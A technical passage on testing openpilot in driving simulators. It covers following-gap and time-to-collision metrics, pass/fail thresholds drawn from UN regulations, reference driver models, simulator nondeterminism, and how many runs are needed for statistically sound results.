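| 70 mph | 45.1 m (1.4 s) | 51.4 m (1.6 s) | 60.8 m (1.9 s) |

Two published figures agree with the rule. The planner tests that Qodo reproduces start "steady state" following at 20 m/s with a 35 m gap, exactly the standard value. Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 26.0 m behind the 30 mph lead vehicle in S1, where the rule gives 25.4 m.

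Under this rule, S1's two initial gaps also create very different starting conditions. At 50 mph behind a car doing 30 mph, the target gap is 102 m. A run that starts at 60 m is already 42 m inside the target, so braking is warranted from the start, while a run that starts at 230 m leaves plenty of time to slow down. Averaging the two groups mixes runs that begin by correcting a short gap with ordinary approaches.

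To compare studies, a tester should convert metres to time headway by dividing by the ego vehicle's speed. The 26 m that Chen and colleagues measured is 1.9 seconds at 30 mph, but the same gap would be only 0.8 seconds at 70 mph. The four settings of one factory ACC range from 25 to 62 m at 50 mph, or 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, and openpilot's standard 38 m falls in the middle. Because openpilot's following distance includes a fixed 6 m that matters less as speed rises, its headway shrinks at higher speeds, so the best comparison uses the same speed.

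Older versions followed at different distances. *Stock Additions* (2022), the notes for a fork, gives 1.8 seconds as stock openpilot's default gap, and comma.ai shortened the gap at almost all speeds in version 0.8.12. The driving mode should matter less, because Experimental mode uses the same policy for lead vehicles and, according to *openpilot 0.9.0*, keeps a similar distance.

The tester also has to wait until the gap has settled. In Chill mode, the planner caps acceleration at 1.6 m/s² from a standstill and 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s, so getting from 30 back to 50 mph after a cut-out takes at least 9 seconds. A sensible measurement is the average gap over 20 seconds in which the closing speed stays below about 0.5 m/s. If the car never meets that condition because its speed keeps swinging, the tester should report the range of the gap instead, since the car never held a steady distance for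 an average to describe.

A car can reach a following distance of 25 m by approaching smoothly or by braking late and hard, so the final distance alone cannot be used to tell the two apart.

### Distance to the lane lines

If a car 1.8 m wide drifts 0.5 m from the middle of a 3.7 m lane, its distance to the nearer line falls from 0.95 to 0.45 m. A negative value means the car has crossed the line. Testers usually report the minimum over the run.

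The reference point matters more here than for any other metric because the distances are small. A camera sits near the middle of the windscreen, so a distance measured from it includes half the width of the car, which in this example gives 1.35 m instead of 0.45 m. A tester who forgets to subtract the 0.9 m would record a comfortable margin even with the wheels on the line. When the car is at an angle to the lane, a front corner is closer to the line than the middle of its side, so the safest method is to calculate the distance for all four corners.

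Time to line crossing is the car's distance from the lane line divided by its sideways speed towards it. It is the steering equivalent of TTC for braking. A minimum distance alone does not show this speed. At 0.45 m from the line, a car drifting at 0.1 m/s has 4.5 seconds before it crosses, while one drifting at 0.5 m/s has 0.9 seconds. On a curve, the tester has to measure the sideways speed relative to the lane, not to a fixed direction.

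The minimum also doesn't show whether the car had one bad moment or weaved constantly, whereas the standard deviation of *y* over the run does. The standard deviation also depends less on the run's length. A longer run gives the car more chances to set a new minimum, so a 100-second run will tend to look worse than a 20-second run with the same steering.

### Choices that change the numbers

A tester should calculate hazard from the simulator's true gap rather than openpilot's own estimate, because that estimate is part of what is being tested. Beck and colleagues compared the two. If the network fails to detect a stopped car, the time-to-collision based on its estimate stays infinite until impact.

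In a separate set of runs, Chen and colleagues imitated a misleading patch on the lead vehicle by adding 38 m to openpilot's distance estimate at gaps under 20 m. In the worked example, openpilot would then perceive a true gap of 15 m as 53 m, giving a TTC of 5.9 seconds instead of 1.7. The difference between the perceived and true values is worth reporting because it shows whether late braking began with a wrong distance estimate.

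Singh and colleagues define the gap as the distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's front bumper to the centre of the lead vehicle's rear bumper. Some logs instead record the distance between the centres of the cars, which adds 4.6 m if both cars are 4.6 m long. In the worked example, at a true gap of 15 m, this raises the calculated TTC from 1.7 to 2.2 seconds and lowers the required deceleration from 2.7 to 2.0 m/s². The calculated TTC is still 0.5 seconds at the moment of impact, so it never reaches zero in the log of a crash.

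TTC becomes erratic when the closing speed is close to zero. If a car is following at 25 m and its closing speed flickers between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s, its TTC jumps between 250 seconds and infinity. These jumps don't affect the minimum TTC, but they make the average meaningless. Testers can either cap TTC at a fixed value, such as 20 seconds, and report the cap, or average 1/TTC, which is close to zero in safe following and increases with danger.

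Each run has its own minimum TTC, and the tester has to combine these minima. The lowest one shows the worst case, but it tends to fall as the number of runs grows. The mean is steadier but can hide a dangerous run. If 19 runs have a minimum of 5 seconds and one has a minimum of 0.5, the mean is 4.8 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* finds no universally best way to combine values over time within a run, and the same caution applies to combining them across runs.

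Chen and colleagues give a minimum TTC of 0.85 seconds for S4, in which 10 of 20 runs ended in an accident, but do not state how they combined the runs. If they measured gaps bumper to bumper, TTC is zero at a collision, so 0.85 seconds cannot be the lowest value over all runs. If it is the mean of each run's minimum, with crashes counted as zero, the ten runs without a crash averaged 1.7 seconds. If they excluded the crashes, those ten runs averaged only 0.85 seconds. Both readings would change if they measured distances between vehicle centres. A 20-row table giving each run's minimum TTC, gap at brake onset and outcome would remove the ambiguity.

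## Setting pass and fail limits

Testers should set pass and fail limits before the first run, because it is easy to choose limits afterwards that suit the results. A minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.7 seconds, for example, can pass or fail depending on the limit.

### Collisions and graded hazards

Contact is the simplest limit. Chen and colleagues count two kinds of accident, which are hitting the lead vehicle, and leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. Each has a matching hazard, a violated margin that could lead to the accident. They give 0.1 m from the lane line as an example but no distance for the lead vehicle, so another laboratory could not reproduce their hazard counts exactly.

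Simply counting crashes gives a touch at walking pace the same weight as a crash at motorway speed. Kristiansson (2022), in *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, grades runs without a crash by minimum TTC and runs with a crash by relative speed at impact. If a car closes at relative speed *c* on a vehicle moving at constant speed, and brakes with deceleration *a* from a distance *d* that is too short to avoid a crash, the relative speed at impact is √(*c*² − 2*ad*). A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3.5 m/s² for a stationary vehicle 50 m away still crashes, but at about 7 m/s and with an eighth of its initial kinetic energy.

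The choice of limit can change the pass rate more than the driving does. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) reports 4,820 runs of a simulated driver behind a braking lead vehicle. The driver passed 73% of the runs if a pass meant no collision, but only 33% if TTC also had to stay above 1 second. It passed 49% under a third limit, which required that the situation never demand more than 80% of the available braking.

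A TTC limit cannot replace the collision check, however. In the cut-ins, the same driver had 538 collisions but only 457 runs with a TTC below 1 second. Some of the other cars hit it from the side and were never in front of it, so there was no TTC to calculate.

### Limits based on what braking can still do

A limit of 1 second is arbitrary, but a tester can calculate one from the brakes. Since the required deceleration behind a vehicle at constant speed is *c*²/2*d*, a car that brakes at *a* needs a gap of at least *c*²/2*a*. Dividing this distance by *c* gives the TTC at which braking must begin:

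TTC needed = *c*/2*a*.

Any delay before the brakes act is added to this. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, uses this formula for cut-ins, with 6 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.35 seconds. The system must avoid the collision if TTC is above the resulting value when the other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. This requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

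At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the regulation's limit is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. With openpilot's braking cap of 3.5 m/s² and the 0.6-second delay that comma.ai measured on a Volkswagen ID.4, the limit is 2.6 seconds. A Level 3 car has to avoid a collision when the time to collision at cut-in is between those values, but openpilot can't.

The car has several lines of defence, so the same formula gives a graded scale. The table is for an ego vehicle travelling at 50 mph, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² after 2.5 seconds, and a factory AEB that brakes at 8 m/s² immediately.

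| What could still prevent the crash | TTC needed, stationary car | TTC needed, lead vehicle at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| A driver responding to a warning | 4.1 s (92 m) | 3.1 s (28 m) |
| openpilot, braking at its limit | 3.8 s (85 m) | 1.9 s (17 m) |
| The factory AEB | 1.4 s (31 m) | 0.6 s (5 m) |

If the warning sounds only when openpilot can no longer brake hard enough to stop in time, a driver who reacts this slowly cannot stop the car in time either, and only the AEB is left. For the warning to count as a safeguard, the test has to require it while openpilot could still stop the car by itself.

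### Warning and emergency-braking thresholds

Chen and colleagues instead sound a forward collision warning when TTC falls below 2.5 seconds of reaction time plus the time a driver needs to stop, *v*/*a*, where *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and *a* is the driver's deceleration. They give no figure for *a*. Their reported thresholds for the six scenarios range from 3.24 to 4.46 seconds. The 4.42 seconds for S1 would fit a car that has already slowed to 30 mph and a driver who brakes at 7 m/s².

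On that assumption, the warning at 50 mph comes at 5.7 seconds. This is conservative for two reasons. A braking car covers the gap at half its initial speed on average, so the TTC it needs is *v*/2*a*, half of what the formula allows. The formula also uses the ego vehicle's speed instead of the closing speed, which treats every lead vehicle as stationary.

The three AEB stages, at *v*/3.8, *v*/5.8 and *v*/9.8, each correspond to a fixed required deceleration against a stationary car. The deceleration is half the divisor, or 1.9, 2.9 and 4.9 m/s² respectively.

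| Threshold at 50 mph | TTC | Braking still needed, stationary car | Gap to a lead vehicle at 30 mph | Braking still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage (90% braking) | 5.9 s | 1.9 m/s² | 53 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| Warning, if the driver brakes at 7 m/s² | 5.7 s | 2.0 m/s² | 51 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| Second stage (95%) | 3.9 s | 2.9 m/s² | 34 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| Full braking | 2.3 s | 4.9 m/s² | 20 m | 2.0 m/s² |

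In the table, the AEB starts braking slightly before the warning sounds at 50 mph, although the warning is supposed to give the driver a chance to act first. The warning comes first at lower speeds, but the order reverses at about 46 mph, or at 58 mph if the driver brakes at 6 m/s². Anyone who copies these formulas should check which comes first over the whole speed range.

Early thresholds are acceptable as triggers in a simulation, where a needless stop does no harm, but they make poor pass limits. An S1 run from 60 m starts at a TTC of 6.7 seconds and would cross the first AEB threshold 0.8 seconds later unless openpilot braked, even though braking at 0.8 m/s² would still be enough to avoid a collision. The full-braking threshold is more useful. Against a stationary car, it almost exactly matches the UN rules' definition of an imminent collision, one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot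 avoid. When the braking needed is between 3.5 and 5 m/s², openpilot can no longer prevent the crash, but the collision doesn't yet count as imminent.

Lane limits need the same treatment. The simulated driver in the study responds when the car comes within 0.5 m of the line, and steers back after the same 2.5 seconds. That is soon enough only if the car drifts towards the line at less than 0.2 m/s. If the driver responded only at the 0.1 m hazard limit, the drift would have to be below 0.04 m/s.

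### Was the crash avoidable?

Unavoidable crashes do not measure the quality of a system, and a score that includes many of them is biased. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* by generating only test cases in which a safe response exists, given how the tested vehicle accelerates and brakes, so any crash is a failure of the system. They criticise the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, for mixing avoidable and unavoidable accidents.

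The sudden stop in S4 shows how hard the distinction can be to make. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and brakes at an assumed 6 m/s², it stops in 15 m. An ego vehicle following 24 m behind at the same speed then has 39 m to stop. Braking at 3.5 m/s² takes 25.7 m, which leaves 13.3 m, or about 1 second of travel, before braking must begin. openpilot therefore avoids the crash if it responds within about a second.

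If the ego vehicle is still travelling at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) when the lead vehicle brakes, it needs 71 m to stop, so the gap has to be at least 56 m even if it brakes without delay. With a gap of 24 m, it hits the stopped car at about 15 m/s. A factory AEB system braking at 8 m/s² could still prevent the collision, but only if it acted within 0.35 seconds.

| Ego speed when the lead vehicle brakes | Gap openpilot needs, no delay | With 1 s delay | Gap a careful driver needs |
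|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 11 m | 24 m | 16 m |
| 40 mph | 31 m | 49 m | 32 m |
| 50 mph | 56 m | 79 m | 50 m |

The last column uses the first driver model described below, with a total delay of 1.15 seconds and 7.6 m/s² of braking.

The 50 mph crash was unavoidable once the lead vehicle braked, because neither openpilot nor the careful driver could have stopped within 24 m. But openpilot had driven to within 24 m of a much slower vehicle without slowing down, although its own following rule sets a gap of 102 m at those speeds. Chen and colleagues report that in the S4 collisions the ego vehicle was still approaching fast, had not slowed for the curve, and ran out of braking distance although the warning had sounded. A tester who judges the response from when the lead vehicle braked would excuse these runs, but one who judges it from when the lead vehicle came into view would fail them.

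The later start is hard to defend. The United Nations rule requires a Level 3 system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. In all other cases, the system is responsible for its own approach speed and distance.

### Reference drivers

Regulators decide whether a crash was avoidable by asking whether a competent driver would have crashed in the same situation. The regulation provides two simulated drivers as guidance, and researchers often add a third benchmark.

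The careful human driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. The driver reacts only if TTC is below 2 seconds in a cut-in, headway is below 2 seconds in a cut-out, or the lead vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s².

**The fuzzy safety model.** This driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The model calculates two gaps, in metres, from the ego speed *v* and the other car's speed *u*:

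safe gap = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe gap = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

The model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s², and braking of 7 m/s² for the other car. It subtracts 2 m from the real gap and compares the result with a safe gap and an unsafe gap. The score is 0 above the safe gap, 1 below the unsafe gap and proportional in between, and the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the score. A second check uses the present closing speed and raises braking towards 6 m/s² when a crash is near. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the two gaps sometimes coincide in this check. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 with no values in between.

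When the fuzzy driver approaches a 30 mph vehicle at 50 mph, it starts to brake at a gap of 70 m and is braking at 1.8 m/s² by 60 m. It would have slowed long before the gap fell to 24 m, so the S4 crash was preventable by this standard. Once both cars are travelling at 30 mph, any gap above 23.7 m is acceptable under the model, and openpilot's usual following distance is just above that limit.

**Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).** Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed this in 2017 as a minimum distance that guarantees safety under stated assumptions. The following car may accelerate at *a* during its reaction time *ρ* and then brakes at *b*, while the lead vehicle brakes at *b*₁:

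*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*b*₁.

Two cars travelling at 30 mph need to be 33 m apart if the response time *ρ* is 1 second, the following car keeps to openpilot's limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². If the following car's braking, *b*, is also 6 m/s², they need 19 m. openpilot follows at about 25 m, so it passes only if the test assumes that the driver will brake harder than openpilot can.

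The benchmarks differ widely. De Gelder and Op den Camp took cut-ins, cut-outs and braking events from drone recordings of German motorways and replayed each with starting headways from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. The first row below is for a driver that applies the regulation's cut-in formula.

| Simulated driver | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | In 8,190 cut-outs | In 4,820 runs with a braking lead vehicle |
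|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful human driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |

The first two models brake only when TTC falls below a threshold and don't account for the lead vehicle's deceleration, so they brake too late. A tester who used the careful driver model would excuse crashes in 27% of the braking runs, compared with 0.3% for the fuzzy model.

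The same driver model can set different limits depending on its parameters. Kristiansson gives the careful driver a delay of 1.15 seconds, while de Gelder and Op den Camp give it 0.6 seconds, a difference of 9 m travelled at 60 km/h. Kristiansson also lets it brake at 0.85 g instantly when time to collision falls below 2 seconds. In a grid of 3,060 cut-ins at 60 km/h, it still crashed more than twice as often as the fuzzy model. Singh and colleagues kept only the fuzzy model's safety checks and reduced them to safe or unsafe, which removes the proportionate braking that distinguishes the model.

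Simplifying a scenario can also change whether a system passes. When de Gelder and Op den Camp made lane changes instantaneous, the simulated drivers generally failed runs that they had passed with the recorded movement. Replacing a lead vehicle's real braking with constant deceleration mostly had the opposite effect, turning failures into passes.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a collision, rather than giving a yes or no answer. This suits borderline cases better, but the paper does not establish whether its driver model is the right one.

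### Applying these standards to Level 2

All of the above was designed for cars that drive without supervision. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, is less strict. A Level 3 system "shall not cause" foreseeable and preventable collisions, while a Level 2 system that detects a collision risk "shall aim to avoid or mitigate" it. The regulation explains that it uses "shall aim to" where a system may not always succeed, so one collision does not prove a breach.

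The rule is firmer about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which the car must have and the assistance system must not switch off. Some cars disable AEB when openpilot is engaged, and that combination would fail this requirement however well it performed in the scenarios. The rule governs the approval of vehicle types, though, so anyone testing openpilot against it is using its standards outside their intended purpose.

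One objection to using the reference drivers is that they brake at 6 to 7.6 m/s², which is harder than openpilot's safety limit allows. In the worked case at 50 mph, the careful driver can stop from any gap above 50 m but openpilot needs at least 56 m, so openpilot would fail between those distances because it obeyed its limit. The argument for using them is that a car with openpilot should do no worse than a careful person driving it, and that other road users don't care which part of the car was responsible for a crash.

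The second argument seems right for the car as a whole, but then the calculation has to include the driver, and the figures for how quickly a driver responds conflict. The careful driver needs 1.15 seconds because that person is already driving, while the supervising driver in the simulations by Chen and colleagues needs 2.5 seconds. At 50 mph, the car travels 30 m in the extra 1.35 seconds, which is more than the entire gap in S4.

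A sensible compromise is to judge each run twice. The first test checks the software by comparing openpilot with an ideal controller that has the same 3.5 m/s² cap and measured brake delay. The second checks whether the combination of the car, its AEB and a slow driver is good enough by comparing it with the fuzzy model. A run can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

### Comfort limits

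openpilot's acceleration limits follow ISO 15622, although Chen and colleagues trace them to ISO 22179, an earlier standard for ACC that works down to a standstill. Above 20 m/s, ISO 15622 allows average braking of 3.5 m/s² over any two seconds, and lets the braking build up by 2.5 m/s³ averaged over one second. Below 5 m/s both limits rise, to 5 m/s² and 5 m/s³.

The braking limit is nearly useless as a pass criterion for openpilot, because the safety code blocks commands for stronger braking. It can only catch a car that brakes harder than commanded, as comma.ai found with a Toyota. Openpilot can fail the limit on how quickly braking builds up, but that limit conflicts with avoiding collisions. At 2.5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 3.5 m/s², which adds about 16 m to the stopping distance from 50 mph compared with instant braking. A developer who softens the braking to pass the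 comfort test has to make the system react earlier, or it will start to fail the collision test.

A system can also satisfy the standard and still brake harder than it needs to. The plotted S1 run averaged 2.6 m/s² of braking, within the 3.5 m/s² limit, but a car that started 60 m back needed only 0.67 m/s². Unnecessarily hard braking can force the car behind to brake hard too. Testers could catch this by comparing the braking used with the braking required, for example by flagging any run that exceeds 2 m/s² when the required deceleration was below 1 m/s² as the hazard first came into view.

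The UNECE text also requires deceleration to stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic unless safety requires harder braking. The Level 3 rule adds a criterion for string instability, in which a following car amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead. openpilot's speed swings behind the steady lead vehicle in S1 would count against it under that criterion.

Comfort results also depend on which runs the tester includes. For *Otonom Sürüş Sistemlerinin Simülasyon Ortamında Güvenlik ve Performans Analizlerinin Doğrulanması ve Onaylanması*, Yetkin, Günaydın and colleagues (2023) simulated 2,076 cut-ins and checked collision-free ones against limits of 6 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. Most stayed within both limits, but some exceeded the jerk limit. However, the software recognised only 194 of the cut-ins as complete manoeuvres, and 812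 of the others ended in a crash. The comfort figures therefore cover fewer than a tenth of the runs, and those were the easier ones.

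## How many runs a result needs

One run without a crash shows that openpilot can get through a scenario, but not how reliably, because the next run from the same starting state may end in a crash. Weng and colleagues saw both outcomes with identical settings in the CARLA simulator, behind a lead vehicle travelling at a steady 20 km/h.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from timing. openpilot consists of many processes that run in parallel and exchange messages, and the simulator adds another. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran openpilot 0.8.5 in CARLA and found that a busy processor could delay the simulated sensor data enough to change whether the car crashed. The delays also kept them from replaying a crash exactly. They solved both problems by making openpilot and the simulator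 wait for each other at every step.

Leaving delays out of the simulation may make openpilot look steadier than it is, because delays in a real car vary. If runs repeat exactly, repeating a test adds no information, so the tester has to vary the starting state instead.

The simulator also adds variation. CARLA runs on a game engine, which spreads its work over several processor cores and the graphics card. The order of the calculations can therefore differ from run to run, as Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. Rounding errors, which people often blame, repeat exactly if the program, the hardware and the order of calculations stay the same. In their tests, the positions of cars and pedestrians were repeatable enough only while the computer ran at 75% load or less, and only up to the first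 collision.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports the same limit. Five CARLA runs with the same random seed matched exactly until a collision, then ended in one of two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Impact speed is therefore a usable measurement, unlike anything recorded after the first contact.

Neural networks also give slightly unpredictable outputs when they run on GPUs. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), this changed the first planned path by a few centimetres, and the closed loop amplified the difference. The standard deviation of a single run's score was 12 points on one GPU model and 16 points across two GPU models, but the mean over all repeated scenarios changed by less than 2 points. Chen and colleagues used two computers with different GPUs, and anyone who does this should record which computer produced each run.

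Simulated sensor noise is the one source of variation between runs that a tester adds on purpose. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times with noise and 30 times without. Results varied even without noise, because processes ran out of step and an optimiser did not always return the same solution. Removing the noise cut the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8 and barely changed the mean, so the later experiments needed only five repeats. The uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so five runs without noise give a slightly more precise mean than 30 with it. A tester who wants to know how often openpilot crashes should still keep the noise, since real cameras and radars have it too.

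### How often verdicts change

Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this hard flakiness and define soft flakiness as the difference between the highest and lowest value of a metric over repeated runs. If the minimum TTC varies between 3.0 and 3.2 seconds, a limit of 1 second gives the same verdict every time, but if it varies between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, the verdict can change from run to run.

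One study found hard flakiness in 1% to 74% of tests across five combinations of simulator and driving system. The combination that tested only lane keeping had the lowest rate. Running each test several times and keeping the worst result exposed 12 to 888 more failures than running each test once. Keeping the worst result helps find faults, but it is a poor way to estimate a failure rate.

The most direct evidence on the two simulators that people use with openpilot comes from the University of Sheffield. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 31.3% gave differing results. In MetaDrive, none did. The same researchers then used a newer CARLA release and shorter scenarios for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving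 Systems*:

| | CARLA | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | TransFuser++, a large neural network | A small network with simulated lidar |
| Scenarios, ten runs each | 220 | 1,000 |
| Scenarios with differing results | 96 (43.6%) | 3 (0.3%) |

These figures also count a scenario as differing if it had one collision in some runs and two in others, so the share of scenarios that changed between pass and fail may be lower. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results, possibly in part because this CARLA release has a known fault in its collision detection.

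One of the least stable scenarios was a motorway cut-in, which ended in six different ways in ten runs. In some runs the other car got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In others it was still behind, and the contact was light enough for the ego vehicle to drive on. The other car's path differed slightly from the start, so the ten runs were not quite the same test. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios diverged within the first three observations, which suggests the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene.

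MetaDrive's figure should not reassure anyone who tests openpilot in it, because the small network in that study is far simpler than openpilot, which runs many parallel processes. When Chen and colleagues ran openpilot in MetaDrive, the sudden-stop scenario ended in an accident in half the runs. MetaDrive is unlikely to have caused the difference between runs, which leaves openpilot's timing and the two different starting positions as possible causes.

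Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for flakiness before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At 100 seconds per run, this takes a little over eight hours. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to verdicts they agree on. But the simulators will disagree most often about borderline cases, which testers most need to understand. Two simulators with similarly unrealistic images could also agree on a wrong verdict.

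### What 20 runs can rule out

If openpilot crashes in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *N* runs in a row without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 14%, 20 clean runs in a row happen about 5% of the time. A tester who has seen 20 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true crash rate is below about 14%, but can't rule out a rate of 10%.

| Clean runs in a row | Accident rate they still allow | Driving time at 100 s per run |
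|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 33 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 8.3 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 83 hours |

For 20 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

If there are some accidents, the tester needs a range with two ends. The exact method for 10 accidents in 20 runs takes as its lower end the rate at which 10 or more accidents would happen only 2.5% of the time, and as its upper end the rate at which 10 or fewer would. This gives 27% to 73%. For one accident in 20 runs the range is 0.1% to 25%, and for none it is 0% to 17%. (The 17% is higher than the 14% above because the method splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends.)

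Those last two ranges overlap almost completely, so the results don't show that a scenario with no accidents in 20 runs is safer than one with a single accident. By contrast, if two scenarios had the same true accident rate, a split at least as uneven as ten accidents to one would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

A tester needs about 55 runs of each version of openpilot to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the crash rate from 50% to 25%. If the rate falls from 10% to 5%, the tester needs about 430 runs of each. Comparing a continuous measurement, such as the gap when braking starts, can take fewer runs, because it can differ between versions even when neither crashes.

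### Repeats that are not independent

Chen and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times, ten from each of two starting gaps. The gap affects whether the cars meet on a curve, where sudden stops were most dangerous, so all ten accidents in the sudden-stop scenario could have come from one gap. If so, openpilot crashed in every run from that gap and in none from the other, and the overall accident rate of 50% would not describe its performance from either.

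Repeats from one position measure how much chance affects the outcome there. They contain no information about a third position, however many there are. The usual correction for grouped data estimates how many independent runs the groups are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group. With 20 runs in two groups of ten, a modest *ρ* of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 10.5 runs, and 20 clean runs then allow an accident rate of about 25% instead of 14%. If the starting position decides everything, *ρ* is 1 and the 20 runs are worth two.

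*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports an experiment in MetaDrive that trained a driving policy from several random seeds and tested each resulting policy over 50 episodes. On the easiest setting, the share of episodes that ended in catastrophe ranged from 8% to 50% between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points. If all the episodes were independent and had the same failure rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points. Each set of 50 episodes therefore gave no more information than about 18 independent ones. The paper bases its comparison of methods on differences between seeds rather than on the pooled episodes.

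The simplest remedy is to give every run its own starting state. A tester can replace ten runs from 60 m and ten from 230 m with 20 runs from gaps drawn at random between those distances, and vary the ego vehicle's speed and lane position slightly. The 20 runs are then independent, and the 14% limit applies to the whole range of starts. This also works in a simulation that repeats exactly, where the tester can still replay any crash by reusing its starting state. A single run from each state can't show how much chance matters there, so it helps to run a few of the states ten times each.

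### Reporting the result

A report should give the number of accidents and runs for each starting state before it combines them. Here is how an invented result with ten accidents in 20 runs would look:

| Starting gap | Accidents | 95% range for the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| 230 m | 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |

The two ranges don't overlap, so the starting gap matters, and a single range for all 20 runs would hide this. A reader also needs to know whether the simulator and openpilot were synchronised, how busy the computer was, and how many runs the tester discarded and why. Some runs are reasonable to discard, such as one in CARLA that Amini and colleagues describe, in which the car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building. But a tester who discards strange crashes and keeps strange successes will lower the measured accident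 rate without noticing, so the tester has to set the rule for discarding runs before the first one.

### Mapping the safe starting states

These calculations apply to starting states that someone chose. Weng and colleagues instead searched for the safe starting states. They describe each state by the gap between the vehicles, the ego vehicle's speed and the lead vehicle's speed. The lead vehicle follows a fixed rule, such as holding its speed.

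The search produces an "almost safe set" of states. The set contains no collisions, and a run that starts inside it has at most a small probability, ε, of leaving it. Staying inside the set is a stricter requirement than not crashing. For example, a run that ends 1 m behind the lead vehicle and still closing has not yet crashed, but it has left the set if that state is unsafe.

Since there are infinitely many states, the method covers them with overlapping boxes. For openpilot, each box reached 3 m and 3 m/s to either side of its centre. The search then works like this:

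1. Treat every box as safe, and set a counter to zero.
2. Pick a box at random and start a run from its centre. If there is a list of unsafe states from earlier crashes, take one off the list and start from the nearest remaining box instead.
3. Let the run continue for a fixed time or until a collision.
4. After a collision, put all the states in that run on the unsafe list. Remove them from the set, together with every state that earlier runs had linked to them, and reset the counter to zero.
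5. After a run without a collision, add any new states it passed through to the set. If there were none and the unsafe list is empty, add one to the counter. Otherwise, reset it to zero.
6. Stop when the counter reaches *N*.

The counter has to restart whenever the set changes, because the earlier clean runs were evidence about a different set. The value of *N* comes from the same reasoning as the 20 clean runs. If the chance of leaving the set were ε or more, *N* runs in a row would all stay inside with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*N*. To make this no larger than a chosen risk of error, β, the tester needs

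*N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Showing with 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001) that the probability of an unsafe run is at most 10% (ε = 0.1) requires 66 consecutive safe runs. Lowering that limit to 1% (ε = 0.01) requires 688. With 20 consecutive safe runs (*N* = 20) and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the limit is 14%.

### What the search found for openpilot

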